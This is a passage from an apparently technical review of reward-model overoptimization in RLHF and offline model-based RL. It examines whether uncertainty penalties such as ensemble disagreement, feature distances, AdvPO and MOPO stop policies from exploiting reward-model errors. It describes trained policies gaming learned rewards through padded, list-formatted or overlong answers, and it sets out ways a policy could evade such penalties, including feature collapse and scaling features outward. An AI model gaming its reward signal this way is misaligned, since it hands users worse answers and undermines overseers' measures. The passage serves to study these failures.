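The penalty selected a correct answer on one more problem than the plain mean did. The 95% interval for that difference runs from two fewer correct answers to five more, and no other rule differed reliably from the mean either. A perfect selector would have found 44 correct answers, so all six rules missed most of the available gain.

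Using several judges helped. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated its selections by less. The panel and the best single judge differed by only three problems, which could be chance. Covariance weighting was the only alternative to the plain mean that did not increase overrating, so the disagreement penalty brought no visible improvement on that measure.

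We would expect these results if the judges mostly shared the same errors, but the results are too weak to show that a penalty doesn't work. Only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the rules had few chances to differ. The search was also limited to 32 candidates, compared with 512 in Yu and colleagues' test on GSM8K, and may have stopped before there was much for a penalty to prevent.

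In a separate experiment in the same paper, Afrin and Shihab roughly estimated how independent real judges are. Four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. With 32 candidates from the smallest generator, using four judges instead of one reduced the overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80, but reduced the loss relative to the best candidate only from 1.80 to 1.62. Errors were measured against a held-out reward model, whose own noise would make the judges look more correlated than they are. Only one panel of four was tested, so the effect of the number of judges can't be separated from the effect of which judges were used.

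The paper also tries to turn the theory into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the selected answer's error that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. The certificate uses two anchors and scores with a known range. With 80 pairs of answers, it was valid but useless in all 855 cases. The estimated variance had a median of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so every limit equaled the largest error the scoring scale permits. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimated variance would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

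### What a feature distance measures

Zhang and colleagues compute u from the last-layer features of a single reward model. Write φ for the feature vector, or embedding, of a prompt and response, and θ for the weights of the head, so that r̂ = θᵀφ. Their estimate is

u = b · √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), with M = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + a small multiple of the identity matrix.

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, chosen and rejected. The formula for u has the same form as the penalty Γ in Jin and colleagues' linear theory. If the features lie along separate axes, M holds the total squared training signal on each axis. With b = 1, a feature vector of length 1 has u = 0.01 on an axis with a total of 10,000 and u = 0.1 on an axis with a total of 100.

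The accompanying theorem shows that, with high probability, the reward model's error is at most u plus a constant. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide and has a positive definite neural tangent kernel, which is a condition on how such a network learns. Under these assumptions, the true reward is a linear function of the features plus a bounded remainder. The proof then treats the uncertainty as uncertainty about the head's weights.

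Zhang and colleagues drop the constant from u because it is the same for every response. But the constant is only an upper limit on the remainder, which varies between responses. An optimizer can search for responses where the remainder is unfavorable, and u will not change. In their experiments, they also tune b instead of calculating it from the theorem, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the estimate.

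They expect the errors to come mainly from the head, which learns only from the preference data. The features should be more reliable because pretraining on a huge body of text makes them suit many tasks. If that is right, u measures the right thing. They found support for this in reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, where u rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards widened. But that policy was maximizing r̂ alone and gained nothing from keeping u low. The result therefore shows that u can detect ordinary overoptimization, but not that it would still do so if the policy were trained to keep u low.

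Even for errors in the head, M can overstate how much the head has learned from the data. This follows from the formulas and is not a finding of Zhang and colleagues. Preference training uses only the difference between the two responses in a pair, but M counts each response separately. Suppose one feature marks computer code, and in 1,000 training pairs, half have code in both responses and half have it in neither. The feature cancels in every comparison, so the head learns nothing about its value. Yet M contains 1,000 examples of it, so adding code to an ordinary answer looks well supported. With b = 1, the feature contributes only about 0.03 to u. Building M from the differences between paired responses would avoid this mistake.

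### Different responses with the same features

Because r̂ and u depend on a response only through φ, no choice of M or λ can separate two responses with the same embedding. Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same point for image classifiers that judge familiarity by the density of training examples in feature space. A collapsed input has the same density as the familiar input whose features it shares.

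Ordinary training causes this. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a network that learns to predict labels can discard much of the information in its input, because that information doesn't help on the training data. The discarded information may be what distinguishes a new kind of input from the old ones.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show how severe this can be. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, then checked whether the uncertainty estimate was higher on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One classifier was 93.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, but its uncertainty was higher for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 picture only 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. A version with constraints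 that roughly preserve the distances between inputs ranked the house number higher 95.9% of the time, but it also used a different network architecture, so the constraints may not explain the whole improvement. A second method reached 87.6% on the same comparison without the constraints, which suggests that the severity of collapse varies considerably.

High accuracy does not rule out feature collapse. In a toy problem in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two networks each classified about 99% of points correctly, but only one had collapsed features. Similarly, a reward model's high accuracy on held-out preferences would not rule out collapse, because those preferences involve the same kinds of response as its training data.

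If a sound answer and a flawed one have the same embedding, they score the same, so collapse alone doesn't make an optimizer prefer the flawed one. Collapse does harm when the policy's responses with a given embedding are worse than the training responses that shared it. Suppose that 90% of the training answers with a careful-looking derivation were correct, and that the features record the careful look but not the correctness. If correct answers are worth 1 and others 0, the reward model learns a score of 0.9 for careful-looking answers, and u is low because such answers are common in the training data. If only 30% of the policy's own careful-looking answers are correct, they are worth 0.3 on average. A policy that switches from short answers worth 0.5 to these raises S and lowers the true reward, and the penalty has no effect on the choice.

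It is uncertain how often collapse happens in language reward models. The evidence above comes from image classifiers and toy problems, and large pretrained models may well retain more information. But *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats collapse as a known difficulty for estimates of this type. Collapse can also cause shared errors in an ensemble whose members start from the same pretrained model.

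### Moving further in a favorable direction

The estimate has another weakness even when the features miss nothing. The following argument is an original derivation from the formula of Zhang and colleagues, not one of their results. Multiply an embedding by a positive number t, which moves it outward along a straight line, or ray, from the origin. The linear head multiplies r̂ by t, and the square root multiplies u by t as well, so

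S(tφ) = t · (r̂(φ) − λ · u(φ)).

If r̂ is more than λ times u, the penalized score S grows without limit along the ray. Otherwise it never rises above zero. The penalty removes the gain in some directions but does not cap it in the others. For example, with λ = 1, a point where r̂ = 2 and u = 0.5 has S = 1.5. Ten times further out, r̂ is 20 and u is 5, so S is 15.

A larger λ removes some of these directions, but removing all of them requires an extreme value. When b = 1, λ is the whole weight on the distance. The highest possible ratio of r̂ to u is √(θᵀMθ), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Apart from the small identity term, this is the square root of the sum of the squared training scores. For 10,000 training responses with scores of typical size 1, the ratio is about 100. At λ = 100 or slightly more, no response, including the good ones in the training data, can have a positive S. Zhang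 and colleagues tried weights of at most √15, about 3.9, in their main method.

Growth along a ray can be correct. If the true reward were linear in the features everywhere, as their theorem nearly assumes, better features would mean a better response at any distance. But there is a limit to how good a summary can be. If the true reward in the example never exceeds 3, at least 12 of the 15 points are residual, the part of the overestimate that the penalty fails to remove.

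In practice, most language models, including the Llama models that Zhang and colleagues used, rescale the last-layer features to a limited size, so a policy can't push them very far in any direction. It can still search for the direction in which r̂ − λu is highest. The limit matters even more for uncertainty estimates that level off, such as those from the Gaussian process that Zhang and colleagues also tried. With the most common settings, a Gaussian process's uncertainty approaches a fixed maximum far from the data, so without the limit, a linear reward would outgrow the penalty in any direction with a positive score.

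*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) finds the same scaling in classifiers, with a more reassuring result. Networks built from piecewise linear units become exactly linear far enough from the training data, and an ordinary classifier's confidence approaches 1 there. If the last layer's weights instead have a normal distribution, the score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, and confidence levels off below 1 because it depends on their ratio, which stays constant. This scaling does not limit a penalized score in the same way, because the penalized score depends on the difference between the two, which keeps growing.

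*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, notes that the limiting confidence can still be too high. It adds a variance term that grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation grows as t^1.5. A penalty of this form would eventually overtake any linear gain. If r̂ = 2t, u = 0.5 · t^1.5 and λ = 1, then S peaks at about 4.7 near t = 7 and is negative beyond t = 16. The researchers designed the term for classifiers. Because it depends on distance from the data, it would stay small for a collapsed response, which lies close to the training examples in the reward model's feature space.

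## Experiments with language reward models

Several groups have optimized a language model against a penalized score and had a separate judge rate the results. An experiment can detect second-order Goodharting only if it records the penalized score, the uncertainty estimate and an independent measure of quality, all on the policy's own outputs. Most of the experiments below record only two of these.

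### How far reward models disagree after selection

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles of reward models in two ways. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble contains one reward model from each of the five pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble contains all five from the same run.

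The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. In XSum/NLI, it summarizes news articles, and the reward model checks whether the article supports the summary. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out preferences. The largest TL;DR models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences showed up in best-of-N selection, where one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. The table shows how much higher that score was than the score of a single random summary.

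| Reward model size | According to the model that chose | According to models with the same pretraining | According to models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 (94%) | 1.11 (80%) |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 (92%) | 1.56 (74%) |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

About three quarters of the apparent gain remained when scored by models with different pretraining, and about nine tenths remained when scored by models with the same pretraining. A finetune ensemble therefore misses at least half of the error that a pretrain ensemble can detect. The remaining gain may not be real either, because all the models learned from the same preferences and the same kind of text. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving had reported negative results with reward ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the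 cause.

Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, most when the KL penalty was weak. But these policies maximized a single reward model's score with no penalty for disagreement, so the result shows only that disagreement can reveal ordinary overoptimization.

### Penalizing the standard deviation

One of the rules Eisenstein and colleagues tested for combining an ensemble's scores penalizes disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean. This is a penalized score with λ = 1. To limit arbitrary offsets between the reward models, they trained each one to keep the sum of the two scores in each preference pair close to zero.

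The main judge was T5-XXL, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preferences. The next table shows how often, at N = 64, it preferred the selected TL;DR summary to one from the starting policy.

| Scoring rule | 220-million models | 3-billion models |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 70.3% | 87.2% |
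| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% |

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the penalty. On Helpfulness, with N = 32, the penalty did slightly worse than the plain mean at every size and with both kinds of ensemble. Afrin and Shihab also found little difference between the penalty and the mean in their audit. But best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 and best-of-32 of at most 2.5, so these comparisons test the penalty only under weak optimization.

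Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several strengths of the KL penalty, roughly to convergence. With the smallest reward models, the reward according to T5-XXL fell sharply at the weakest KL penalty:

| Scoring rule (220-million models) | TL;DR, KL coefficient 0.03 | TL;DR, 0.01 | Helpfulness, 0.05 | Helpfulness, 0.025 |
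|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.46 | −1.78 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | −0.25 | −0.96 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

These policies overoptimized a score that already included an uncertainty penalty. On TL;DR, the decline erased all of the improvement over the most tightly restrained policy, which had a KL coefficient of 0.5 and also scored −0.96. With pretrain ensembles, optimizing the penalized score led to a larger drop than optimizing the plain mean. With finetune ensembles, the plain mean led to the larger drop, so the difference between the two rules may be due to chance.

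Second-order Goodharting would look like this to someone who measured only quality. But the results don't include the ensemble's disagreement on the policy's outputs. If disagreement rose as quality fell, the penalty was too weak. If it stayed low, the cause could be errors the ensemble members share, or the noise in a standard deviation computed from five numbers.

With the two larger sizes of reward model, T5-XXL's ratings showed no such decline for the penalized pretrain ensembles. This evidence is weakened by the fact that T5-XXL was trained on the same preferences as the reward models and may share their mistakes. PaLM 2, a second judge that was not trained on those preferences, rated only the runs with 3-billion-parameter reward models. Its ratings showed more cases than T5-XXL's did where quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

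### Habits that the whole ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked by hand for ways in which the trained policies departed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long. Annotators had preferred longer summaries only slightly.
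- The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled in length.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers. A short, vague summary says little that the article could contradict.

Policies trained against individual members developed the same habits as the policy trained against the ensemble, so the researchers conclude that the members agree in rewarding those habits. The agreement was weaker for lists, whose share reached about 50% with only three of the five members. A disagreement penalty might have had some effect on lists, but there would have been less disagreement to penalize on length, which grew substantially with both the ensemble and its members.

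These policies maximized the ensemble's mean score, with no penalty for disagreement among its members. The habits are therefore direct evidence that the members share errors, but only indirect evidence about penalties. Measuring how much the members' scores varied on the long summaries would have shown whether a penalty could discourage such summaries.

How much harm this did is also partly a matter of judgment. T5-XXL's rating was still rising at the settings used for the length and list results. On TL;DR, with the same size of reward model, weakening the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 raised the rating from 1.85 to 2.04. T5-XXL may have learned the same bias toward length, and PaLM 2 didn't rate these runs. People probably don't want Reddit summaries twice as long, but no independent judge measured how much worse the longer ones were.

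In one clear case from the paper's Helpfulness data, a policy wrote a long reply that didn't answer the question, and every reward model in an ensemble gave it an above-average score. Eisenstein and colleagues explain such cases by noting that ensemble members tend to disagree most on inputs near the boundary between good and bad, and can be too confident about inputs far from the training data. Optimization pushes the policy away from that boundary, into regions where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

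### Conservative scores with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

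Each ensemble had five reward models that shared one pretrained model. They differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. The researchers compared the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

In best-of-N, Coste and colleagues went up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With reversed labels, the gold score eventually fell when samples were selected by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were selected by its lowest score or with the variance penalty. All the ensemble rules finished well above the average single reward model, by up to about 75%. Without reversed labels there was little overoptimization to prevent, and Coste and colleagues say it was difficult to observe at the values of N they could run. The evidence for success in best-of-N therefore comes mainly from the experiments with reversed labels.

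Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient 20 times as large, 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

The conservative runs stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. The researchers suggest that performance would stay close to optimal however far optimization went, but these runs do not establish this because they kept the KL penalty. With a fixed KL coefficient, training approaches a fixed best policy, so further steps bring the policy closer to it without increasing the optimization pressure indefinitely. A harder test would weaken the KL penalty in stages and train to convergence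 each time.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's variance during reinforcement learning, which few other experiments did. With reversed labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% when it maximized the penalized score with λ = 0.1. The penalty thus kept the policy away from answers on which the members disagreed, as intended.

The small rise in variance seems less reassuring given the runs without a KL penalty. In those runs, the gold score still fell somewhat when the policy was trained on the penalized score, while disagreement apparently stayed almost level, which is the pattern expected of second-order Goodharting.

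But the match is incomplete. The variance and the gold scores appear in separate results, which may use different values of λ. The variance also still rose by 20%, and λ = 0.1 is a light penalty, so the remaining decline could come from outputs on which the members did disagree. In separate experiments, however, the final gold score changed little across most reasonable values of λ, which suggests that a low λ was not the main problem. That comparison covers overall performance, not the size of the decline without a KL penalty.

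Sample answers suggest that the gold model has limits too. When asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the policy trained with the variance penalty compared it to a library, then wrote four times that users can access data "quickly and easily". When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, it named the right one but placed it 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. The policy trained with a single reward model was even more repetitive, and two prompts are too few to judge average quality. But these answers show that a policy can avoid overoptimization, as measured by the gold model, and still write padded or false answers.

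Validation loss didn't predict which reward models would be overoptimized. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each of five ensemble members individually, the member with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The two papers' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, reinforcement learning against a penalized score still led to overoptimization when the reward models were small and the KL penalty was weak or absent. The papers differ on how much the penalty helped. Coste and colleagues found that it beat the plain mean at every reward model size. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters), the penalized policy won 59.0% of comparisons against policies trained on single reward models, while the policy trained on the mean won 50.8%. Eisenstein and colleagues found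 no consistent advantage over the mean.

The source of the labels probably explains much of this. Randomly reversed labels have no pattern for the reward models to learn, and members that see them in a different order can fit them differently. The ensemble's variance did start much higher when a quarter of the labels were reversed. A variance penalty can detect these errors because they differ between members. Human preferences also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, and every member can learn and exaggerate those in the same way.

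Experiments that use a gold model to define quality can't detect some of these errors. If the gold model scores padded answers higher, reward models that learn to do the same are counted as correct. With human labels, a judge such as PaLM 2 can at least rate answers differently from the preference data.

The training data also covered the policy's outputs better in the synthetic experiments, where the starting policy wrote the answers for the preference data. In the experiments with human labels, the answers generally came from other models, so the reward models were scoring text somewhat unlike their training data even before optimization began.

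The experiments also differ in how long they trained their policies. Eisenstein and colleagues used 20,000 steps on both preference tasks and trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, whereas Coste and colleagues usually stopped at 3,000 steps and measured results during training. A policy measured partway through training may not have found the highest-scoring behavior available at its KL divergence, so it may not have exploited the reward model as much as it could. This applies only to reinforcement learning, because in best-of-N the synthetic experiments by Coste and colleagues applied far more optimization pressure, with N up to 12,500 instead of 64.

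The strength of the penalty is a less likely explanation. In best-of-N, Coste and colleagues mostly subtracted half the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the whole standard deviation, which is a larger deduction whenever the standard deviation is below 2. A standard deviation of 2 or more would be unusual, because a response that leads by 2 points already wins 88% of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose results were less favorable, therefore probably used the heavier penalty.

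### Training against a feature distance

Zhang and colleagues used the feature-based estimate from the previous section, rather than an ensemble, to train policies. The simpler of their two methods subtracts a penalty from each response's score. The other, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), penalizes the policy's average behavior.

AdvPO compares the policy's responses with a set of acceptable reference responses, such as the ones that annotators preferred. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the references. AdvPO considers every setting of the head's weights within a certain distance of the learned weights θ̂ and judges the policy by the least favorable one. The result is

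θ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where M summarizes the features in the preference data, as before, and b sets how far the weights may be from θ̂.

The first term is the policy's lead over the references according to the learned reward, and the second is the uncertainty in that lead. AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, which would subtract the average of the individual distances. That average is never smaller than the distance of the average, which AdvPO subtracts. If half the responses differ from the references in one direction and half by the same amount in the opposite direction, g is zero and so is the penalty.

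Such canceling is harmless for errors in the head, because the head is linear and its errors on the two halves cancel too. It is a loophole only for flaws that the features do not represent, and a penalty on each response would also miss those.

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with the same gold model they had used to check u. They reversed 30% of the labels and removed the KL penalty to encourage severe overoptimization. Over 1,500 steps, standard reinforcement learning raised the learned reward, but the gold reward began to fall on both a dialogue dataset and TL;DR. Under AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high, and u on the policy's responses stayed stable.

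The researchers recorded everything needed to detect second-order Goodharting and didn't find it. But u was stable partly because of how they chose the penalty's strength. They tried four values of b² and looked for one that kept u stable late in training and gave a high reward on validation prompts, so they would have rejected settings that let u keep rising. The gold reward is more informative because it shows that quality did not decline while u was stable.

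The policy also stayed close to its starting point, with a small KL divergence. AdvPO worked by discouraging the policy from moving far, so the experiment shows little about low-u errors that might exist further away.

A second set of experiments used human preferences and a mild KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the final policies' answers in both orders. When its verdicts conflicted or it judged the answers tied, three people decided. The table gives only wins and losses.

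| Comparison | Dialogue (200 prompts) | TL;DR (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against no penalty | 67–54 | 50–30 |
| AdvPO, against no penalty | 62–40 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO, against no penalty but with references | 71–50 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without references | 73–61 | 74–17 |

The penalty on each response did better than no penalty, although chance could easily explain the 67–54 result. AdvPO did better still, but on TL;DR much of its advantage seems to come from the reference responses. Its lead shrank from 75–18 to 55–39 when the unpenalized method also used them. These comparisons cover one final policy per method, which the researchers selected using validation prompts. They show that a penalty can help, but not how it would fail under more optimization pressure.

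Zhang and colleagues also found that disagreement within some ensembles tracks reward error poorly. They measured disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models on outputs from an ordinary run that maximized the learned reward of a 7-billion-parameter model. On TL;DR, disagreement did not rise steadily as the gap between learned and gold reward widened, and using five models instead of three didn't fix this. The policy was not trained to keep this disagreement low, so the problem was a poor estimate, not exploitation.

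### Preferring familiar answers in best-of-N

Yu and colleagues trained their predictor, the small network whose error serves as u, only on a 3-billion-parameter policy's answers to GSM8K problems. They then applied it to MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which includes problems outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

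| Selection rule | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, the penalized score was clearly overoptimized, with accuracy falling from 18.5% to 11.0%. Accuracy is also a better measure of quality than a gold model's score. But the last row suggests that second-order Goodharting was not the cause. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the lowest u gave 22.1% accuracy. If answers with very low u were often bad, that rule should have done badly too. More likely, the reward model gave some wrong answers such high scores that the penalty did not outweigh the error, and a larger λ would have helped.

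Selecting by u alone also tests how easily u can be exploited. Between the best N and N = 512, scores fell by about 1 point on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard and by 1.7 points on MATH-500. Searching for the lowest u therefore did little damage at N = 512, where the KL divergence is about 5.2.

The format of the answers may be part of the explanation. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final number after a particular marker, and answers that didn't follow it tended to have a high u. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer without the marker first among 1,000 answers. The penalty dropped it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th place to first.

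Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems, most answers are correct and the penalty filters out those that don't follow the format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following instructions better rather than from detecting errors in the reward model. On tasks without a fixed format, the penalty could help less.

Their tests also show that choosing the predictor with the lowest training loss can give a worse penalty. Four simplified predictors had training losses of 0.24 to 0.28 when reconstructing the reward model's features, and gave accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2% at N = 512. Two larger predictors cut the loss to 0.127, but accuracy was only 78.4% to 80.2%. The larger networks probably learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers too, so those answers no longer stood out.

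The main results report accuracy as N grows but not the average u of the selected answers. They can therefore show whether the penalized score fails, but readers have to infer why from indirect comparisons, such as the one with the penalty alone.

### How much the experiments settle

| Experiment | u on the policy's outputs | Measure of quality | Result at the highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
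| Eisenstein and colleagues, penalized reinforcement learning, 220-million reward models | Not reported | T5-XXL, trained on the same preferences | Large decline |
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-12,500 | Not reported | Gold model | No decline |
| Coste and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | Up by about 20% | Gold model | Some decline |
| Zhang and colleagues, AdvPO with synthetic labels | Stable | Gold model | No decline |
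| Yu and colleagues, BigBench-Hard, N = 512 | Not in the main results | Correct answers | Large decline |

None of these experiments provides complete, direct evidence of second-order Goodharting. Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty come closest, but they don't show whether a larger λ would have stopped the decline. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found are direct evidence for the argument's main premise, that reward models in an ensemble share errors that a policy will amplify. The declines they found under a penalized score fit the argument, but also simpler explanations.

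Three results count against the argument at the pressures tested: the best-of-12,500 experiment, the AdvPO runs with synthetic labels, and the finding that selecting for low u alone did little harm. The first two used randomly reversed labels, which favor penalties that detect individual error, and the AdvPO policy stayed close to its starting point. The answer format may partly explain the third. All three are still evidence that low-u errors were too rare to matter within the range searched, which for best-of-N was a KL divergence of 5 to 8.

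A more decisive experiment would need little new equipment. It would use human preferences and a pretrain ensemble, and train policies to convergence under progressively weaker KL penalties at several values of λ. At each stage, the researchers would record S, u and ratings from people who had not labeled the training data. If the ratings fell at every λ while u stayed low, rescoring the outputs with newly trained ensemble members would show whether the original members shared an error or agreed by chance.

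## Evidence from offline model-based reinforcement learning

Experiments with language models rarely show how wrong a reward model is on a policy's own outputs, because each measurement needs a person or a gold model. Researchers who train simulated robots can use a physics simulator to measure a learned model's errors exactly at every step. In offline model-based reinforcement learning, they also face the same problem as RLHF engineers, policies that exploit a learned model's errors, and use the same defence, an uncertainty penalty. This makes their field the closest parallel to penalized reward models.

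### A learned simulator in place of a learned reward

An engineer in this setting has a fixed log of a robot's past behavior and cannot collect more data. Each entry lists the robot's state (such as the positions and speeds of its joints), its action, the reward and the next state. A neural network called the dynamics model learns from the log to predict the next state and the reward. The policy then trains on simulated sequences called rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state in the log. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the two alternate for a set number of steps.

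The dynamics model is least accurate where the log has few examples. A policy that maximizes predicted reward tends to move toward states where the model's errors raise that reward, much as a language model moves toward answers that r̂ scores too high. The usual remedy is again to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the dynamics model is uncertain.

Most of the experiments below use D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Walker2d run on two legs, and Hopper jumps on one. The "random" logs come from an untrained policy and the "medium" logs from a partly trained one. The "mixed" logs record a policy's experience during training, and the "medium-expert" logs combine medium and expert behavior. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. Training normally doesn't use MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind these tasks,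 but researchers can use it afterwards to compute the true next state for almost any state and action.

### MOPO and the true-error penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy on the penalized reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where s is the state and a is the action. Here u has to cover errors in the predicted next state, which cost reward indirectly because the robot ends up somewhere other than predicted. If no single reward exceeds r_max in size and each further step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the rest of a trajectory is worth at most r_max/(1 − γ). The theory therefore sets λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1.

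With this λ, MOPO has the same guarantee as the penalized score S if, for every state and action, u is at least the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate MOPO uses in practice "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they treat λ as a setting to tune. Each network in an ensemble predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. It depends on how much spread each network has learned to predict, not on how much the networks disagree, and a network can predict a small spread around the wrong answer.

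They also tried penalizing the true prediction error, measured with the simulator, instead of u, a comparison that would be very hard to run with human preferences. Two of their four tasks used mixed logs from D4RL. The other two gave the robot a new goal. A cheetah had to learn to jump using logs of running, and a four-legged "ant" had to learn to run at an angle using logs of running straight ahead. The table shows average returns, which are raw totals of reward, not scores out of 100.

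| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | Cheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

On the two new goals, the policy had to leave the familiar data, and it succeeded only with the penalty. If the policy had been exploiting gaps in the error estimate u, penalizing the true error instead would have closed those gaps and raised the return. Doing so raised the return by 9% on HalfCheetah but lowered it by 5% on the jumping task, so mistakes in the estimate seem to have had little effect on these two tasks.

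This is some of the best evidence against second-order Goodharting, but it covers only one robot. The true-error penalty is also an imperfect benchmark, because it treats errors of the same size alike, whether they raise or lower the predicted reward. With the ant, MOPO succeeded at angles of 30 and 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90. Confident errors could have caused the failure, or the penalty could have kept the policy too close to the data, and the returns alone aren't enough to tell which.

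### Replaying exploitative policies in the real simulator

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared uncertainty estimates directly with the true error. For a conventional first test, they trained dynamics models on one log, applied them to logs that other policies had produced with the same robot, and checked whether the estimated uncertainty was higher where the predicted next state was further from the recorded one.

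Their other test used states that a policy had reached by exploiting the model. They trained policies inside the model from four random seeds, with no penalty, for 500 iterations. For each policy they compared the return that the model predicted with the return in the real simulator, and they kept the five policies with the most extreme overestimates. They let these policies generate rollouts in the model and recorded u at every step. Then they loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo and computed what would really have happened next. (Some imagined states had such extreme values that the simulator could not process them, so the researchers limited the range.)

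The next table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the true error. A correlation of 1 means that u ranks the errors in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its ranking doesn't help predict their order.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
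| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
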